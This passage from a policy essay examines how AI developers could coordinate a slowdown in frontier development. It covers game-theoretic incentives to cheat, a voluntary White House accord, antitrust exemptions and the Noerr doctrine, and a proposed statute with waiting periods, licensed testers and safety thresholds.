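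The agreement could also require members to spend on safety whatever they save on capability research. Sincere members would accept this more readily than self-interested ones, so the requirement would make the slowdown less suspicious but also less stable. If the firms that earn 725 by holding back and 825 by cheating each see a 10% chance that their own breach would destroy everyone's business, they keep the agreement at any discount factor above about 0.10. If they have to give up the 100 they save by holding back, the threshold rises to 0.65.

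Anthropic's recent conduct is some evidence of its sincerity. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Reassigning skilled staff is a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay. However, Amodei concedes that smaller research projects have continued during the delay and will make up for part of it.

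The choice of evaluators can also make rivals suspicious. The American Conservative points out that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's published finding that Anthropic had understated its own acceleration suggests that the connection has not made METR lenient. Still, rivals would have less reason for suspicion if the government or the companies being compared with Anthropic chose the evaluators.

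### An accord, an exemption or a statute

The table lists possible routes to outside enforcement, which differ mainly in whom they bind and what happens to a party that cheats.

| Route | Who is bound | Limit on speed | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six signatories, voluntarily | None | None in the text, though the FTC might act |
| Antitrust exemption | Companies that choose to make an agreement | Whatever they agree | Damages for breach of contract, if the exemption makes the contract lawful |
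| Statute, as Amodei proposes | Every American frontier developer | A waiting period and safety thresholds | Government power to block unsafe models |

In the one-page accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee them. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and wrote that it might make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law (The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). The text creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge and sets no standards for what an auditor must test (National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."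 Zuckerberg signed it despite his opposition to a slowdown, which is consistent with the accord having nothing to do with speed.

The accord may be easier to enforce than it looks. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the FTC could punish companies that break their public promises. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it could easily pursue a company that advertises an audit it never commissioned. Developers might use the same approach to limit their speed. If each one separately published a limit on its own work, the FTC could penalise a firm that lied about keeping to it, without any agreement between rivals. However, a company could openly withdraw its limit at any time. If it promised to slow only when named rivals did, its position would start to resemble that of Valassis.

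In September, Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building defences against competitors. The American Conservative sees even the narrow waiver as permission to form a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and say safety talks can be structured while the country waits for better leadership.

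Companies can hold talks without an antitrust exemption, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, by the lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), lists precautions for doing so. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 also protects companies from antitrust liability when they make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate suppliers of medical equipment. The section exists to help industry meet national needs, so using it to hold a product back would stretch that purpose.

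Felstead opposes a general exemption but would like the Justice Department and the FTC to say when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. The two agencies have been consulting on new guidance for collaborations among competitors. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and an American exemption, even one from Congress, would not protect the companies from the European Commission. An exemption would also leave out any developer that didn't want to join the agreement. It would make an agreement easier to keep, but would not give developers a reason to sign one.

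*The statute.* Amodei's second essay says that voluntary measures can't secure wide compliance and only a law can. He lists five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of a model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government bodies or licensed independent testers would examine models, and the government could block dangerous ones.
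- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- A speed limit, possibly the wait of 60 to 90 days, would keep AI systems from building their successors without humans in the loop.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes this as more detailed than anything OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI has proposed.

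A statute limiting the pace of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, and AI companies may jointly ask Congress for one even though they could not safely agree on the same limit among themselves. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), a case about railways that had campaigned together for laws against truckers, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint lobbying, even when the lobbyists want to destroy their competitors. Because this protection doesn't depend on the companies' motives, Congress would have to judge whether a rule served public safety or the companies that asked for it.

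Congress has not been eager to legislate. Felstead called legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote the day after the second essay that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Some opponents want a stricter law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for humans to control. That ban would remove the reward for building such AI first, at least for developers whom American law can reach.
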